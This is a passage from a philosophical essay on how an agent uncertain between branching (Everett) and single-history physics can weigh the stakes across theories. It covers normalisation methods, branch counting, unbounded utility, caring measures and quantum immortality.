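Other people also need to know what someone believes. In one of Tsakas's examples, an investor asks a real estate expert about future house prices, not whether the expert would buy a house, because she has her own investment to make. Suppose a friend of Vera's has the same two columns with a scale factor of 2, so he should choose the coin if his credence in branching is above 1/3. If he trusts Vera's judgment and she tells him 0.2, he should become an astronaut. If she instead tells him 0.5, the figure that fits her choices when k is set to 1, he will choose the coin, because that figure reflects how much she cares as well as what she believes.

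A defender of the view can reply that answering a friend is also an act, and that Vera's weights explain it like any other. But we can't explain why she answers 0.2 without mentioning both what she thinks is true and what she wants for her friend. Her answer to Karni's question is also a problem for the view, because if she can say what she would choose were branching 50% likely, she has an attitude to the stakes that doesn't depend on how likely she thinks branching is.

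The view is more plausible for Bohmian mechanics and the Everett reading, since no experimental prediction depends on the agent's credences in them. But people still argue about which is true. Someone who thinks Bohm's particles are an unnecessary addition to quantum mechanics may lower her credence in them for that reason. It would be odd for the same argument to make her care less about what would happen to her if the particles existed.

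## How should the stakes under one theory be weighed against those under another?

The would-be astronaut needs a scale factor, k, to choose, even though her choices would not reveal it to anyone else. Suppose her credence in branching is 0.3. The coin is then the better option if k is above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Her two columns of utilities are consistent with any positive k, so she has to find k some other way. Most of the methods come from economists who compare different people's utilities, or from philosophers who ask what to do when we are unsure which moral theory is true.

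### Direct judgements and common anchors

She could judge directly how much is at stake under each theory. Suppose the two theories are equally likely and she will be a philosopher under both, but she can choose one of two improvements. The first makes her an astronaut if there is a single history. The second applies if the universe branches, and gives her a one-in-five chance, decided by a distant digit of π, of being an astronaut in every branch. If she finds the improvements equally good, then 0.2k = 1, so her scale factor k is 5.

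This assumes that she has a settled view about such cases. We can test that by repeating the question with other improvements, such as going from astronaut everywhere to the mixture, since every version should give the same k. If one version gives 5 and another gives 2, at least one of her judgements is wrong, but we can't tell which from this method. She may also favour the branching improvement because she finds a branching universe grand. That would be a reason to increase the constant b, but not to change k.

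Another method is to find something that matters equally under both theories, such as a lifetime of weekly headaches. Suppose that in a single history she would accept at most a 10% risk of becoming a philosopher to avoid the headaches, so they lower her utility by 0.1. In a branching universe, she would accept at most a 5% risk of being a philosopher everywhere to avoid having the headaches everywhere, so they lower her utility by 0.05 on that column's scale. If the headaches are equally bad in both cases, 0.05k = 0.1 and k = 2.

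Jacob Ross proposed a similar method for moral theories in 2006, using outcomes whose value the theories agree on. Pettigrew sees a problem with applying it to people whose values change. In his example, Aneri might train as a police officer, and expects that she would then value conformity more. Eating chocolate ice cream could still add as much value to an outcome as it did before, but the value of the complete outcome could not stay the same, because every complete outcome also includes her career, and her view of each career would have changed.

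The same is true of the headaches, because a single history with headaches and a branching universe with headaches are different worlds. The anchor therefore determines k but not b. This is not enough for Pettigrew, because Aneri's choice affects which future self she will have, and each self's utilities have their own constant. The astronaut's choice doesn't affect the physics, so she needs only k unless she follows evidential decision theory.

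However, the choice of anchor can decide the answer. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord) gives the example of someone unsure whether to maximise people's total wellbeing or their average wellbeing. If we assume the two theories agree about worlds containing one person, the total view has far more at stake in a world of billions and will settle almost every decision about population. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds containing 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will settle almost every such decision. The headaches raise the same problem. "Equally bad under both theories" could mean that headaches on every branch are as bad as headaches in a single history, or that headaches on one branch are. If there are a million branches that count separately, the stakes under the branching theory are a million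 times larger on the second reading than on the first.

### Equal ranges and equal variance

The remaining methods use only the numbers in the two columns. The simplest treats the gap between the worst and best options as equal under every theory, which, as we saw, makes her k 2/3. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this rule for moral theories, and economists call it the zero-one rule.

The result depends on which options we list. If we list only the two careers, both distances are 1 and k is 1. If the astronaut also imagines a branching universe with forty different careers and gives it utility 4, k falls to 0.25. She would then need a credence above 0.8 to choose the coin, where 0.6 was enough before, even though she has only imagined a better option. Pettigrew makes the same objection with the example of a man called Michael, whose utility for lemon ice cream rises under the zero-one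 rule each time he imagines a worse torture.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that the rule depends only on each theory's extremes. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that classes nearly all acts as either forbidden or permitted. Giving the two theories equal ranges makes telling a lie under the second as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the first. So Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

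They recommend equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean. The variance takes every option into account. Suppose that one theory gives half of a hundred options utility 0 and half utility 1, while another gives one option 0, one option 1 and the rest 0.5. Equalising the ranges would leave both theories unchanged. Equalising the variances multiplies the second theory's utilities by about seven relative to the first's, because nearly all of the second theory's options have the same utility.

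Their main argument is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on a decision. A theory that values all options equally has no influence, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. For the one-history column (1, 0, 0.5), the nearest is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), at a distance of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. For the branching column (1, 0, 1.5), it is (0.83, 0.83, 0.83), at a distance of about 1.08. Equalising the distances gives k = 0.71/1.08 ≈ 0.65, the same value as equalising the variances.

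The argument uses ordinary geometric distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning supports equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore add a second argument, based on voting. It requires that a tiny increase in the agent's credence in any theory improve her decisions by the same amount, measured on that theory's normalised scale. They prove that only equal variance meets this requirement.

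| Method | k | The coin is better if her credence in branching is above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | 5 | 0.17 |
| Headaches | 2 | 0.33 |
| Equal ranges | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Equal variance | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With a credence of 0.3, she should choose the coin only if she goes by her direct judgement. Another rule, from *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, equalises the distance from the average option to the best across theories, which would make k 0.75. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this rule because it favours a theory with a few terrible options over its mirror image, a theory with a few wonderful ones.

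Equal variance also depends on which options are listed. If the astronaut can choose among gold, silver and copper quantum coins, all equally good, k falls from 0.65 to 0.54. Any rule of this kind leads to cyclic preferences if we apply it afresh to each decision. Suppose someone has credence 1/3 in each of three theories. She ranks three careers A > B > C under a collapse theory, B > C > A under Bohmian mechanics, and C > A > B under branching. When only two careers are available, normalising makes the gap between them equally large under every theory, so she prefers the one ranked higher under two of the three theories. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

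Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid the cycles by normalising once, over all the decisions the agent might face, weighting each by how likely she originally thought she was to face it. Few people could do this calculation, but the researchers accept this because they want a standard for correct decisions, which people need not be able to apply.

A more basic objection is that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss it and disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories actually compare. The objection seems right for preferences about physics. If the astronaut cares five times as much about what happens in a branching universe, setting k to 0.65 misdescribes what she wants. Equal variance is more useful to someone who has no view about the stakes but still has to choose.

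### Do these comparisons mean anything?

Pettigrew argues that the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity. The more strongly someone wants a thing, the more she hopes for it, the more its loss disappoints her, and the greater the risks she will take to get it. He quotes Harsanyi's example of a person who risks his life to escape a government that has barred him from university. His willingness to take that risk is good evidence that he values education very highly. On this view, preferences among gambles usually measure the strength of a desire accurately but don't define it, just as a thermometer measures temperature without defining it.

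If Pettigrew is right, the astronaut's two columns measure amounts of the same thing, so it makes sense to compare them. She is also better placed to do this than Aneri, because she has both sets of preferences now, while Aneri has to compare her present wants with those of a future self she may not understand.

Pettigrew's own solution for Aneri is to compare the change in her utility for one outcome with the difference between her present utilities for two outcomes. The astronaut can adapt this by comparing worlds across theories. Suppose she judges that being an astronaut everywhere is better than being an astronaut in a single history, by the same amount that being an astronaut in a single history is better than being a philosopher in one. Then k + b = 2. If she also judges that being a philosopher is equally bad under both theories, then b = 0 and k = 2.

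Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Gustafsson and Olle Torpman for the view that such comparisons are never possible between moral theories, and Broome for the view that they almost never are. Broome argues that each theory has its own units of value. A sceptic about the astronaut could add that gambles measure her wants only within one column. To compare columns, she has to rely on how disappointed she imagines she would be, which may depend on how vividly she pictures each universe. Pettigrew allows that measurements of desire can go wrong, but it is hard to see how anyone could detect a mistake in this one.

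The sceptic still has to say how she should choose. Without a scale factor, she can rule out being a philosopher, which is the worst option under both theories, but she can't choose between being an astronaut and the coin. Gustafsson and Torpman defend acting on whichever moral theory one finds most credible. Applied to physics, that rule gives advice that depends on how we count theories. Someone with credence 0.4 in branching, 0.3 in collapse theories and 0.3 in Bohmian mechanics would choose the coin. If we count the last two as a single theory with credence 0.6, she would become an astronaut.

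### When one theory decides everything

So far k has been no larger than 5, but some ways of valuing a branching universe make it enormous. Suppose the universe has a million branches and its value is the sum of their values. Being an astronaut in every branch then counts a million times as much as being an astronaut in a single history, so k = 1,000,000. Even if her credence in branching is only 0.001, its weight in her decision is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, against 0.999 for a single history. The ratio is about 1,000 to 1, so she should choose almost as if she were certain that the universe branches.

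If she instead counts each branch by its Born weight, the branches together count as 1, however many there are, so k = 1. Branching and one-history physics then get weights of 0.001 and 0.999, and one-history physics outweighs branching by about 1,000 to 1. Her credence is the same in both cases, so the millionfold change comes entirely from how she adds up value.

Born weights imply that k = 1 only if an agent also assumes that a total weight of 1 carries the same stakes as one history. The weights determine how the branches compare with one another, while k compares the whole universe with a single history. Deutsch and Wallace's argument that a rational agent must use Born weights does not remove the need for this assumption, because it concerns choices made within a branching universe.

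The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more extreme conclusion from adding up branches in *How to Create Immensely Valuable New Worlds by Donning Your Sunglasses* (2018). A photon that reaches a polarised lens may or may not pass through, and on a simple picture of splitting, the world divides each time. He estimates that wearing sunglasses on a beach would expose the lenses to about 10¹⁸ extra photons a second, creating 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ new worlds. If each world is good and their values add up, a day at the beach does far more good than a donation to fight malaria. The conclusion holds even if one's credence in splitting is only 0.001%.

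*Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* describes a simpler case, in which a quantum experiment either makes a device beep or doesn't. Afterwards there are two worlds with the same people and animals in them. For a consequentialist who counts branches, running the experiment seems to double the total value, or the total harm if life is bad on balance.

One reply is that splitting divides a world's value between its successors. Schwitzgebel finds this no less strange, because the value of our world would then fall sharply every second. Two commenters on his post defended Born weights. One imagined a world that splits into branches A and B of equal weight, after which B splits equally into C and D. Before the first split, a person who follows the Born rule cares twice as much about happiness in A as in C. If the second split doubled the total value, A's value would also have to double,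 even though nothing had happened to A.

Schwitzgebel answered that the happiness in A stays the same, and the added value comes from the existence of a new world. Someone who values every new world at $10 will go broke if people keep offering to create worlds for $9, but this isn't a money pump, because she gets what she wants each time. The other reader suggested that a split replaces one world with two whose weights add up to the original weight. Schwitzgebel accepted using these weights to decide where to send money before a split, but not to value a world that already exists. After twenty tosses of a quantum coin, every resulting branch has less than a millionth of the original weight, but it would be odd for the people there to conclude that their lives had become almost worthless.

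*Ethics in Many Worlds* raises a different worry, that taking the wise option might make another version of oneself more likely to take the unwise one. If so, prudence would pass one's mistakes on to someone else. But decisions are not normally settled by quantum chance. When a person thinks carefully and settles on the wise option, most of the Born weight goes to branches on which she takes it. Ethics therefore stays much the same for someone who values branches by Born weight, but someone who goes by the number of branches has to rethink a good deal of it, and must first work out how many branches there are.

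### How many branches are there?

That question may have no answer. In current versions of the Everett interpretation, branches come from decoherence, in which contact with the environment stops parts of the quantum state from interfering with one another. Greaves emphasises in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2004) that this involves no multiplication of mass or energy. Branches are patterns in a single quantum state, and interference between them fades gradually, so there is no exact point at which one pattern becomes two.

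Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, identifies another problem with simple counting. A single measurement produces huge numbers of branches for each result, which differ in irrelevant details such as the positions of air molecules. As long as no amplitude is zero, these numbers depend on the apparatus and not on the amplitudes. Suppose we prepare an electron's spin to point closer and closer to "up". The state approaches one in which "down" never occurs, but the proportion of branches with the result "down" stays the same until it drops to zero at the limit.

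Saunders proposes dividing the state into branches of equal amplitude and counting them. The ratios between the counts agree with the Born rule, but the total depends on the amplitude we choose for each branch. Halving that amplitude quadruples the total. This doesn't affect Saunders's explanation of probability, which uses only the ratios, but the astronaut would need the total to compare a branching universe with a single history.

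Wallace concedes in *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper he does not necessarily still endorse, that wanting as many successors as possible does not seem obviously unreasonable. He objects that nobody could act on this want, because it would require tracking every radioactive decay and predicting how much branching each act will cause for the rest of time. He compares it to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. A person who said she wanted this would have to choose partners on other grounds, which would have a better claim to be her real desires. One of Schwitzgebel's commenters thought that the amount of splitting is probably the same whatever we do, in which case the sunglasses would not help either.

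By 2012 Wallace held that the number of branches is not a meaningful quantity, because a finer description of the state always gives more branches until they begin to interfere, and the point at which they do is vague. Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, replies that vagueness doesn't make counting impossible, since we can consider every acceptable way of drawing the boundaries and accept whatever holds on all of them. Khawaja is concerned with credences, but the reply also applies to value. If every acceptable count is at least a million, then an agent who adds up value across branches and has credence 0.001 in branching should base her choice on the branching theory, whichever count she uses. Vagueness alone therefore doesn't prevent that theory from dominating, which is avoided only if we have no reason to care about the number of branches.

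### Larger and infinite universes

The stakes under a theory depend on how much an act can change if the theory is true, so a theory does not dominate just because it describes a large universe. Suppose one cosmology has a trillion times as many galaxies as another, and the agent can affect only her own planet under both. The extra galaxies may make the first universe better or worse, but that difference belongs in the constant b, and k can still be 1. In a branching universe, her act has consequences on every later branch, so adding up the branches raises k. Distant duplicates of her raise k only if she treats their choices as tied to her own.

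Infinite universes make acts hard to compare even for someone who is certain of the physics. *The Disconcerting Many-Worlds Theory* (2019) considers a person who can spend $100 on a treat that produces one unit of wellbeing or on a charity that produces 100. If the universe already contains infinite wellbeing, the total is infinite either way, so a utilitarian who compares totals has no reason to prefer the charity. She could compare only the differences her acts make, 1 and 100. But that doesn't help if an act has infinitely many good consequences, as it might with infinitely many branches. Any nonzero credence in such a theory then outweighs every finite consideration, and two acts with infinite value count as equal even if one seems much better.

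Unbounded utility is a problem even if every possible universe is finite. Suppose that for each universe there is another so much better that the agent would trade the first for a gamble with equal chances of the second and some bad universe X₀. We can then form a series X₁, X₂, X₃, ... in which the agent would make this trade from each universe to the next. Let L be a lottery that gives X₁ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.

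1. Replace each prize in L with an even chance of the next prize or X₀. The agent prefers every replacement to the original prize, so she should prefer the new lottery to L.
2. The new lottery gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. This is just L with X₁ replaced by X₀, which is worse, so she should prefer L to the new lottery.

To avoid the contradiction, she has to give up unbounded utility, the principle that improving every prize improves a lottery, or the assumption that her preferences cover lotteries with infinitely many prizes. Savage's axioms rule out unbounded utility, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1970. Giving up the assumption about infinite lotteries could matter even if nobody offers them, because someone who has some credence in each of an endless series of ever larger cosmologies may already face one.

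### Limits, discounts and acceptance

One response is to put an upper limit on utility. For example, a universe with N good branches might have utility N/(N + 1,000), which never reaches 1. A million good branches then have utility 0.999, and a single good history, counted as one branch, has utility of about 0.001. If the credence in branching is 0.001, the two theories have about equal weight, and raising the number of branches from a million to a trillion makes almost no difference.

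The drawback is that the agent becomes extremely cautious once things are going well. Given a million good branches for certain, she would refuse a 99.8% chance of a trillion with a 0.2% chance of none, because the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.998 and the certain million has a utility of 0.999. The value of a life also comes to depend on how many good branches exist. Ten more are worth about a million times as much to her if there is one already as they are if there are a million, although the people on them live exactly the same lives. If the limit is set too high, one theory can still dominate. With k as large as a billion, a credence of one in a million is enough.

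Discounting still adds up the parts, but gives each one less weight when there are more of them. Born weights do this for branches, and average wellbeing does it for people. The drawback, as Schwitzgebel pointed out, is that a headache matters less on a low-weight branch even though it hurts just as much.

An agent could instead lower her credence in each theory in proportion to its stakes. She would then have to be nearly certain that the universe isn't large, whatever astronomers found, just because a large universe would matter more. Ignoring all credences below some threshold avoids this, but the result depends on how she divides up the theories. If the threshold is 0.0001 and her credence in branching is 0.001, she takes branching into account, but if she divides it into a hundred versions with credence 0.00001 each, she ignores them all.

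Equalising the variances also prevents one theory from dominating the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the example of a near-absolutist theory that forbids lying except to bring about a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If this theory agrees with utilitarianism about the value of a life, a credence of 0.0001% in it is enough to rule out almost every lie. Equalising the variances stops this, but it overrides the stakes as the agent herself sees them.

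She could also accept that the theory with the most at stake should decide. If, on reflection, she cares about the number of branches, a credence of 0.001 in branching is no reason to ignore it, just as a small risk of fire is no reason to go without insurance. This works as long as the stakes have some limit. Without a limit, she may always be able to think of a less likely theory with even more at stake, and her decision will depend on when she stops looking.

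## What can an agent want in a branching universe that it could not want in a single history?

In a branching universe, the would-be astronaut's preference for the quantum coin is about the whole arrangement of branches, with an astronaut on some and a philosopher on others. The preference is between outcomes within one theory, so it doesn't come from a scale factor.

Price (2008) argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that a new ontology always brings new things an agent could have preferences about. Decision theory tells an agent how to choose given what she cares about, and it lets her care about anything real. On the Everett interpretation, the quantum state with all its branches is real, so she can rank whole states directly. The advice to maximise the Born-weighted average of the branches' utilities amounts to one way of ranking whole states, and an agent who already ranks them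 differently can ignore it without making a mistake in reasoning.

In a branching universe, an agent might, for example, prefer to receive money on low-weight branches, or care about branches on which she doesn't exist. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* defends both possibilities by arguing that a bet's value depends on what the agent wants now, regardless of what the people on the branches will want later.

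### Utility for a whole distribution

Let w be the total Born weight of the branches on which she is an astronaut, and suppose she is a philosopher on all the others. For a fair quantum coin, w is 0.5, but physicists can prepare a measurement with any other value. Her utility for the arrangement is V(w), with V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1 as in her branching column. The axioms do not determine the values in between, just as they do not determine the 1.5.

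A single formula covers three attitudes she might have:

V(w) = w + s × w(1 − w)

The term w(1 − w) is zero when she has the same career in every branch and largest when the weight is split evenly between the two careers. The number s measures how much she likes or dislikes differences between branches.

| Attitude | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (s = 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
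| Equality between branches (s = −1) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Variety (s = 4) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

An agent who uses the weighted average values the coin at 0.5, as she would in a single history, so branching makes no difference to her choices. An agent who favours equality values it at only 0.25, because it leaves some of her successors worse off than others. The would-be astronaut favours variety, and with V(w) = w + 4w(1 − w) she values the coin at 1.5, as shown in her column.

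We can find out which attitude someone has by letting her choose between the quantum coin and a gamble in which a distant digit of π decides whether she becomes an astronaut on every branch or a philosopher on every branch. The π gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 for all three agents. The first is indifferent between the two gambles, the lover of equality prefers the digit, and the lover of variety prefers the coin. Their attitudes to differences between branches are therefore separate from their attitudes to risk.

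The would-be astronaut's utility rises until w = 5/8, where it is about 1.56, and then falls. She likes variety but prefers being an astronaut to being a philosopher, so her favourite arrangement is an uneven split. She prefers any w between 1/4 and 1 to being an astronaut everywhere.

An uneven coin can also help when Iris doesn't know the physics. She has credence 0.5 in branching and a scale factor of 1, so the fair coin and being an astronaut are both worth 1 to her. A coin with weight w for "astronaut" is worth w in a single history and V(w) in a branching universe, so its expected value is w + 2w(1 − w). This is greatest at w = 0.75, where it equals 1.125. If offered a coin that favours "astronaut" by three to one, Iris should therefore choose it over both of her original options.

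The formula describes someone who wants both lives to exist. A person who wants to experience both gets nothing from a quantum coin, since nobody on any branch lives both lives. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the example of a student who wants to study both physics and history full time and lets a quantum coin decide between them. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) objects that each of the student's successors will miss one of the subjects. This objection is right about a student who wants to learn both subjects herself, but it doesn't affect one who is glad that another version of her is learning the other subject.

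### Caring about branches without being uncertain

People normally weight possible outcomes because they don't know which one will happen. According to Greaves in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, someone who believes in branching and knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about. If she is about to measure an electron's spin, she knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". She could be uncertain which of them will be her only if there were a fact about this that she didn't know. Greaves thinks there is no such fact, because both successors are connected to her by the memory and causation that normally make a future person the same as a present one.

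She can still have reason to give one successor's interests more weight. In Greaves's example, she hates olives and has to decide whether to sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, someone will force-feed olives to her "up" successor and give chocolate to her "down" successor. If she doesn't sign, neither successor gets any food. Suppose chocolate has utility 1, no food 0, and olives −1. If she cares about the "down" successor to degree 0.7 and the "up" successor to degree 0.3, signing has a weighted utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, compared with 0 for not signing, so she signs.

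Greaves calls these degrees of care a caring measure and proposes that they equal the Born weights. They take the place of probabilities in the calculation, although they don't measure ignorance. Greaves suggests thinking of a high-weight branch as containing more of the agent's future than a low-weight one, though it is no more real.

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, also defends caring about several future selves. In any universe, people plan for tomorrow because of how tomorrow's person is connected to them, and Wallace sees no reason why any such successor should matter less when there are several.

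An example from Price supports Greaves's claim that the agent need not wonder which successor she will be. A man is deciding how to benefit a group of children, and he cares only about their total happiness. He then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. If he will still care about all the children, the news gives him no reason to change his decision. If he will care only about the child he becomes, he still need not change it, because he already knew that some child would have that point of view. He may start to favour his future self, but rationality doesn't require it.

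Price prefers the caring measure to theories on which the agent is uncertain about her future, but he thinks it is only one way of ranking whole arrangements. It values an arrangement by multiplying the utility on each branch by the agent's degree of care for that branch, then adding the results. This calculation cannot produce the astronaut's preference if the two careers keep their utilities of 1 and 0. If she cares about the astronaut branches to degree q, the coin is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which is never more than 1, the value of being an astronaut on every branch.

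She could avoid this by changing the utilities. Being a philosopher while another version of oneself is an astronaut is arguably a different outcome from being a philosopher when no other version is an astronaut. If each career has utility 1.5 when the other also exists, the coin has value 1.5 under any caring measure. Wallace treats Elga's example this way, provided that the person is content to keep the career the process gave her. But he warns that we could not begin to do decision theory if the utility of every outcome depended on how it came about, because the same reward would never appear in two different acts. In the astronaut's case, the utility on each branch would have to change whenever w changed in order to match V(w), and it would already equal V(w) before any averaging.

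### Is it like dividing goods among people?

Price compares choices in a branching universe to decisions about a group of people. We don't usually think that a large enough benefit to some people justifies any harm to another, and he doubts that harm on a low-weight branch is so different.

In his main example, a shark at Bondi Beach bites off a swimmer's right leg. A clinic offers to grow a mirror-image copy of the swimmer's left leg and attach it in place of the missing one. He might die or lose the other leg too, but the risk is small and seems reasonable to accept. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, remove the copy's only leg and attach it to him, leaving a legless copy to wake up in another ward. He now feels much worse about the operation. Knowing that he will certainly be the one with two legs doesn't reassure him, and neither does hearing that the other ward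 is on a branch with very low weight.

The example is meant to show that an unlikely harm differs from a harm on a low-weight branch. In the first version, the swimmer can ignore the man who might lose both legs because he is confident that no such man will exist. In a branching universe, he knows that the man will exist. Price argues that a caring measure would therefore have to justify neglecting someone the agent is certain exists, and justify it as well as confidence that he doesn't exist would.

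Some of the swimmer's discomfort with the clinic may come from the fact that he gets his new leg by taking it from the copy. In an ordinary quantum gamble, a loss on one branch doesn't supply the gain on another. A better comparison would be an operation that succeeds on most branches and fails on a few. It is less clear that he should refuse that operation, especially since almost anything he does, including staying in bed, may go badly on some branch.

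In Price's other case, a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, and six children are better off. Many people would still choose the first because the second is unfair. Price uses the case to argue that a reasonable person can reject an arrangement that is at least as good for every individual as the alternative.

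Suppose seven branches have equal weight. The agent can be a philosopher on all of them or become an astronaut on six, so w is either 0 or 6/7. With s = −1, V(6/7) is about 0.73, so she still chooses to become an astronaut on six. She would prefer to remain a philosopher on all seven only if s were below −7. At s = −8, the fair coin would be worth −1.5, far worse than philosophy everywhere. An agent could have this preference, but a dislike of inequality strong enough to match the legacy case is much stranger when nobody on one branch can ever meet or envy anyone on another.

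Greaves replied to Price at a 2007 conference that what matters is whether the individuals are the same person, not how many there are. A person facing an ordinary risk has one future self and a person facing a quantum measurement has many, but in both cases every future self is her, whereas a parent's seven children are different people. On this view, maximising a weighted average is right for branching for the same reason it is right for ordinary risk, but it is wrong for dividing goods between different people. Price answers that decision theory gives no special status to an agent's future selves, as the reincarnation example shows. The physicist Sean Carroll holds that people on different branches are no longer the same person, so a gain to one doesn't compensate another for a loss. This seems to favour Price, although Carroll doesn't reject Born weights.

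Wallace argues that a weighted average can accommodate much of what Price wants. Someone moved by the legless man can give the man's condition a much lower utility, so that even a low-weight branch containing him outweighs modest benefits in other branches. Wallace adds that he feels no inclination to do this himself. Refusing absolutely to accept any such branch, however low its weight, would require an infinitely bad outcome, which Wallace's axioms exclude.

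But this solution doesn't work for the legacy. If more money is better for each child, raising six of the utilities and leaving the seventh unchanged can only raise their weighted average. Someone who still prefers the equal division must care about how the children compare with one another. The shark victim, by contrast, may only want to avoid terrible outcomes, which is a concern about each branch separately.

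### Counting only the branches where one survives

Price also mentions people who might accept fewer successors in exchange for better lives. The extreme case is quantum Russian roulette, which the physicist Euan Squires described in the 1980s. A quantum measurement determines whether a device instantly kills the player, so she survives on some branches and dies on the others.

Suppose that the device kills her on branches with a total weight of 0.99 and makes her an astronaut on the rest. If death has utility −10, the weighted average is 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 1 = −9.89. But suppose that she counts only the branches on which she is alive. She then adds up weight times utility on those branches and divides by their total weight:

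0.01 × 1 / 0.01 = 1

The game is now as good as being an astronaut everywhere, and it would be even if she survived on only a millionth of the weight. But if she died on every branch, the formula would divide by zero and give no answer. So she needs a separate rule to rank certain death below even the most dangerous version of the game.

Supporters of quantum immortality, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, think the player should always expect to survive, because she can only find herself on a branch where she is alive. Carroll objects that many people dread sudden death for its own sake, and the branches on which it happens are as real as the others. The philosopher David Papineau points out that people reasonably care about things they won't experience, such as what happens to their garden after they die. Wallace adds that if being unable to experience death were a reason to disregard it,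 nobody in a single history should expect to die either.

O'Brien defends a more limited version, in which the agent ignores branches without living successors only when she evaluates her own experiences. She can still count her family's grief on the branches where she dies. O'Brien replies to Wallace that a branching universe, unlike a single history, guarantees that someone will continue the agent's life. Papineau thinks O'Brien confuses a survivor's certainty after the game with certainty before it, and that if half the weight goes to survival, the agent's chance of surviving was one half. O'Brien answers that there is no such objective chance if every result occurs, and that whether to care about the other half is what they disagree about.

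O'Brien also distinguishes the question of what will happen from the question of where the agent should expect to find herself. The second question is conditional on her having a successor. He compares it to a person asking what kind of home they could give a child if they had one. That person leaves out futures without a child as irrelevant, rather than giving them a value of zero.

The comparison is good, but it doesn't give a reason to play the game. A person who knows what home she could give a child still has to decide whether to have one, which means considering life without one. Similarly, a preference about how one's life goes if one survives doesn't determine whether one prefers survival to death. The player might strongly prefer being an astronaut to being a philosopher on the branches where she survives, and also want to survive on as many branches as possible.

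In a story meant to make quantum immortality more appealing, O'Brien imagines that fusion reactors supply nearly all of humanity's energy. Physicists then calculate that within minutes the reactors should have triggered vacuum decay, a change in the state of space that would spread at the speed of light and kill everyone without warning. But the reactors have been running for more than twenty years. The survivors conclude that the universe branches and that they are on one of the very rare branches where it hasn't happened yet. Shutting down the reactors immediately would cause famine and war. At first many people are terrified, but the world looks safe, and over time most of them stop minding that they die on nearly every branch.

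O'Brien takes this to show that counting only the surviving branches is the attitude people could live with. He accepts that the survivors may be biased towards thinking that everything is normal, but suggests treating their attitude as evidence of what they value. But the story follows only the people who survive. In branches with almost all of the weight, nobody is left to get used to the danger. Similarly, a driver who has never had an accident may stop worrying about speeding even though he still values his life.

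Even someone who accepted O'Brien's view would have reason to avoid most real versions of the game. The view applies most clearly when death comes at the moment of branching. If a quantum event exposes the player to a fatal dose of radiation and she takes a week to die, she has a living successor on that branch who will suffer.

A theory without branching can also give her successors elsewhere. *Forever and Again* (Turchin 2018) treats quantum immortality as a special case of "multiverse immortality", which requires a very large universe and a view of identity on which copies count. If a single history contains distant duplicates of the player, and an ordinary revolver kills some and spares others, she could disregard the dead ones there too. The wish to count only survivors therefore depends on how many versions of her exist, whether or not quantum mechanics produces them.

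### Caring about chances in a single history

Someone in a small single history, without duplicates, could try to apply the variety formula to chances. Let w be her chance of becoming an astronaut. If she gives the gamble a utility of w + 4w(1 − w), a fair coin toss again has a utility of 1.5, even though she will have only one career. The independence axiom rules out this utility unless she treats "philosopher after a coin toss" and "philosopher" as different outcomes.

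People sometimes make such distinctions. Wallace describes a student who would rather study physics than history but tosses an ordinary coin to choose between them, because he finds it comforting not to have to make the decision himself. For him, studying history after the toss is better than studying physics without one. Wallace uses the example to argue that a taste for variety raises no special problem for branching.

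Greaves similarly compares someone who ranks branching universes arbitrarily to someone in a single history who ranks arrangements of chances arbitrarily. Both rankings can be consistent, but decision theory normally rules out the ranking of chances, because its axioms require the value of a gamble to depend on the value of its outcomes. Greaves thinks it is just as legitimate to impose such axioms on the ranking of branching universes.

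Price admits that a person who thinks chances are real might care about them directly, but he gives two reasons why this differs from caring about other branches. First, the extra branches are essential to the Everett interpretation, whereas nobody has to accept chances as additional things in the world. Second, the branches contain more of what people already care about, such as lives and pains, while chances by themselves would interest only a metaphysician. Price supports this with Papineau's observation that people who act to make a result likely want the result itself, and don't get what they wanted if it was likely but didn't happen.

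Suppose a coin toss decides whether a woman becomes an astronaut or a philosopher. She becomes a philosopher, and later learns that someone rigged the coin to give that result. In a single history, she may resent having had no real chance of becoming an astronaut, but her life as an astronaut would also not have existed if a fair toss had come out the same way. In a branching universe, she learns that a life she thought existed in another branch doesn't exist. So even if she gives the same utilities to chances as to branches, she has lost something different in each case.

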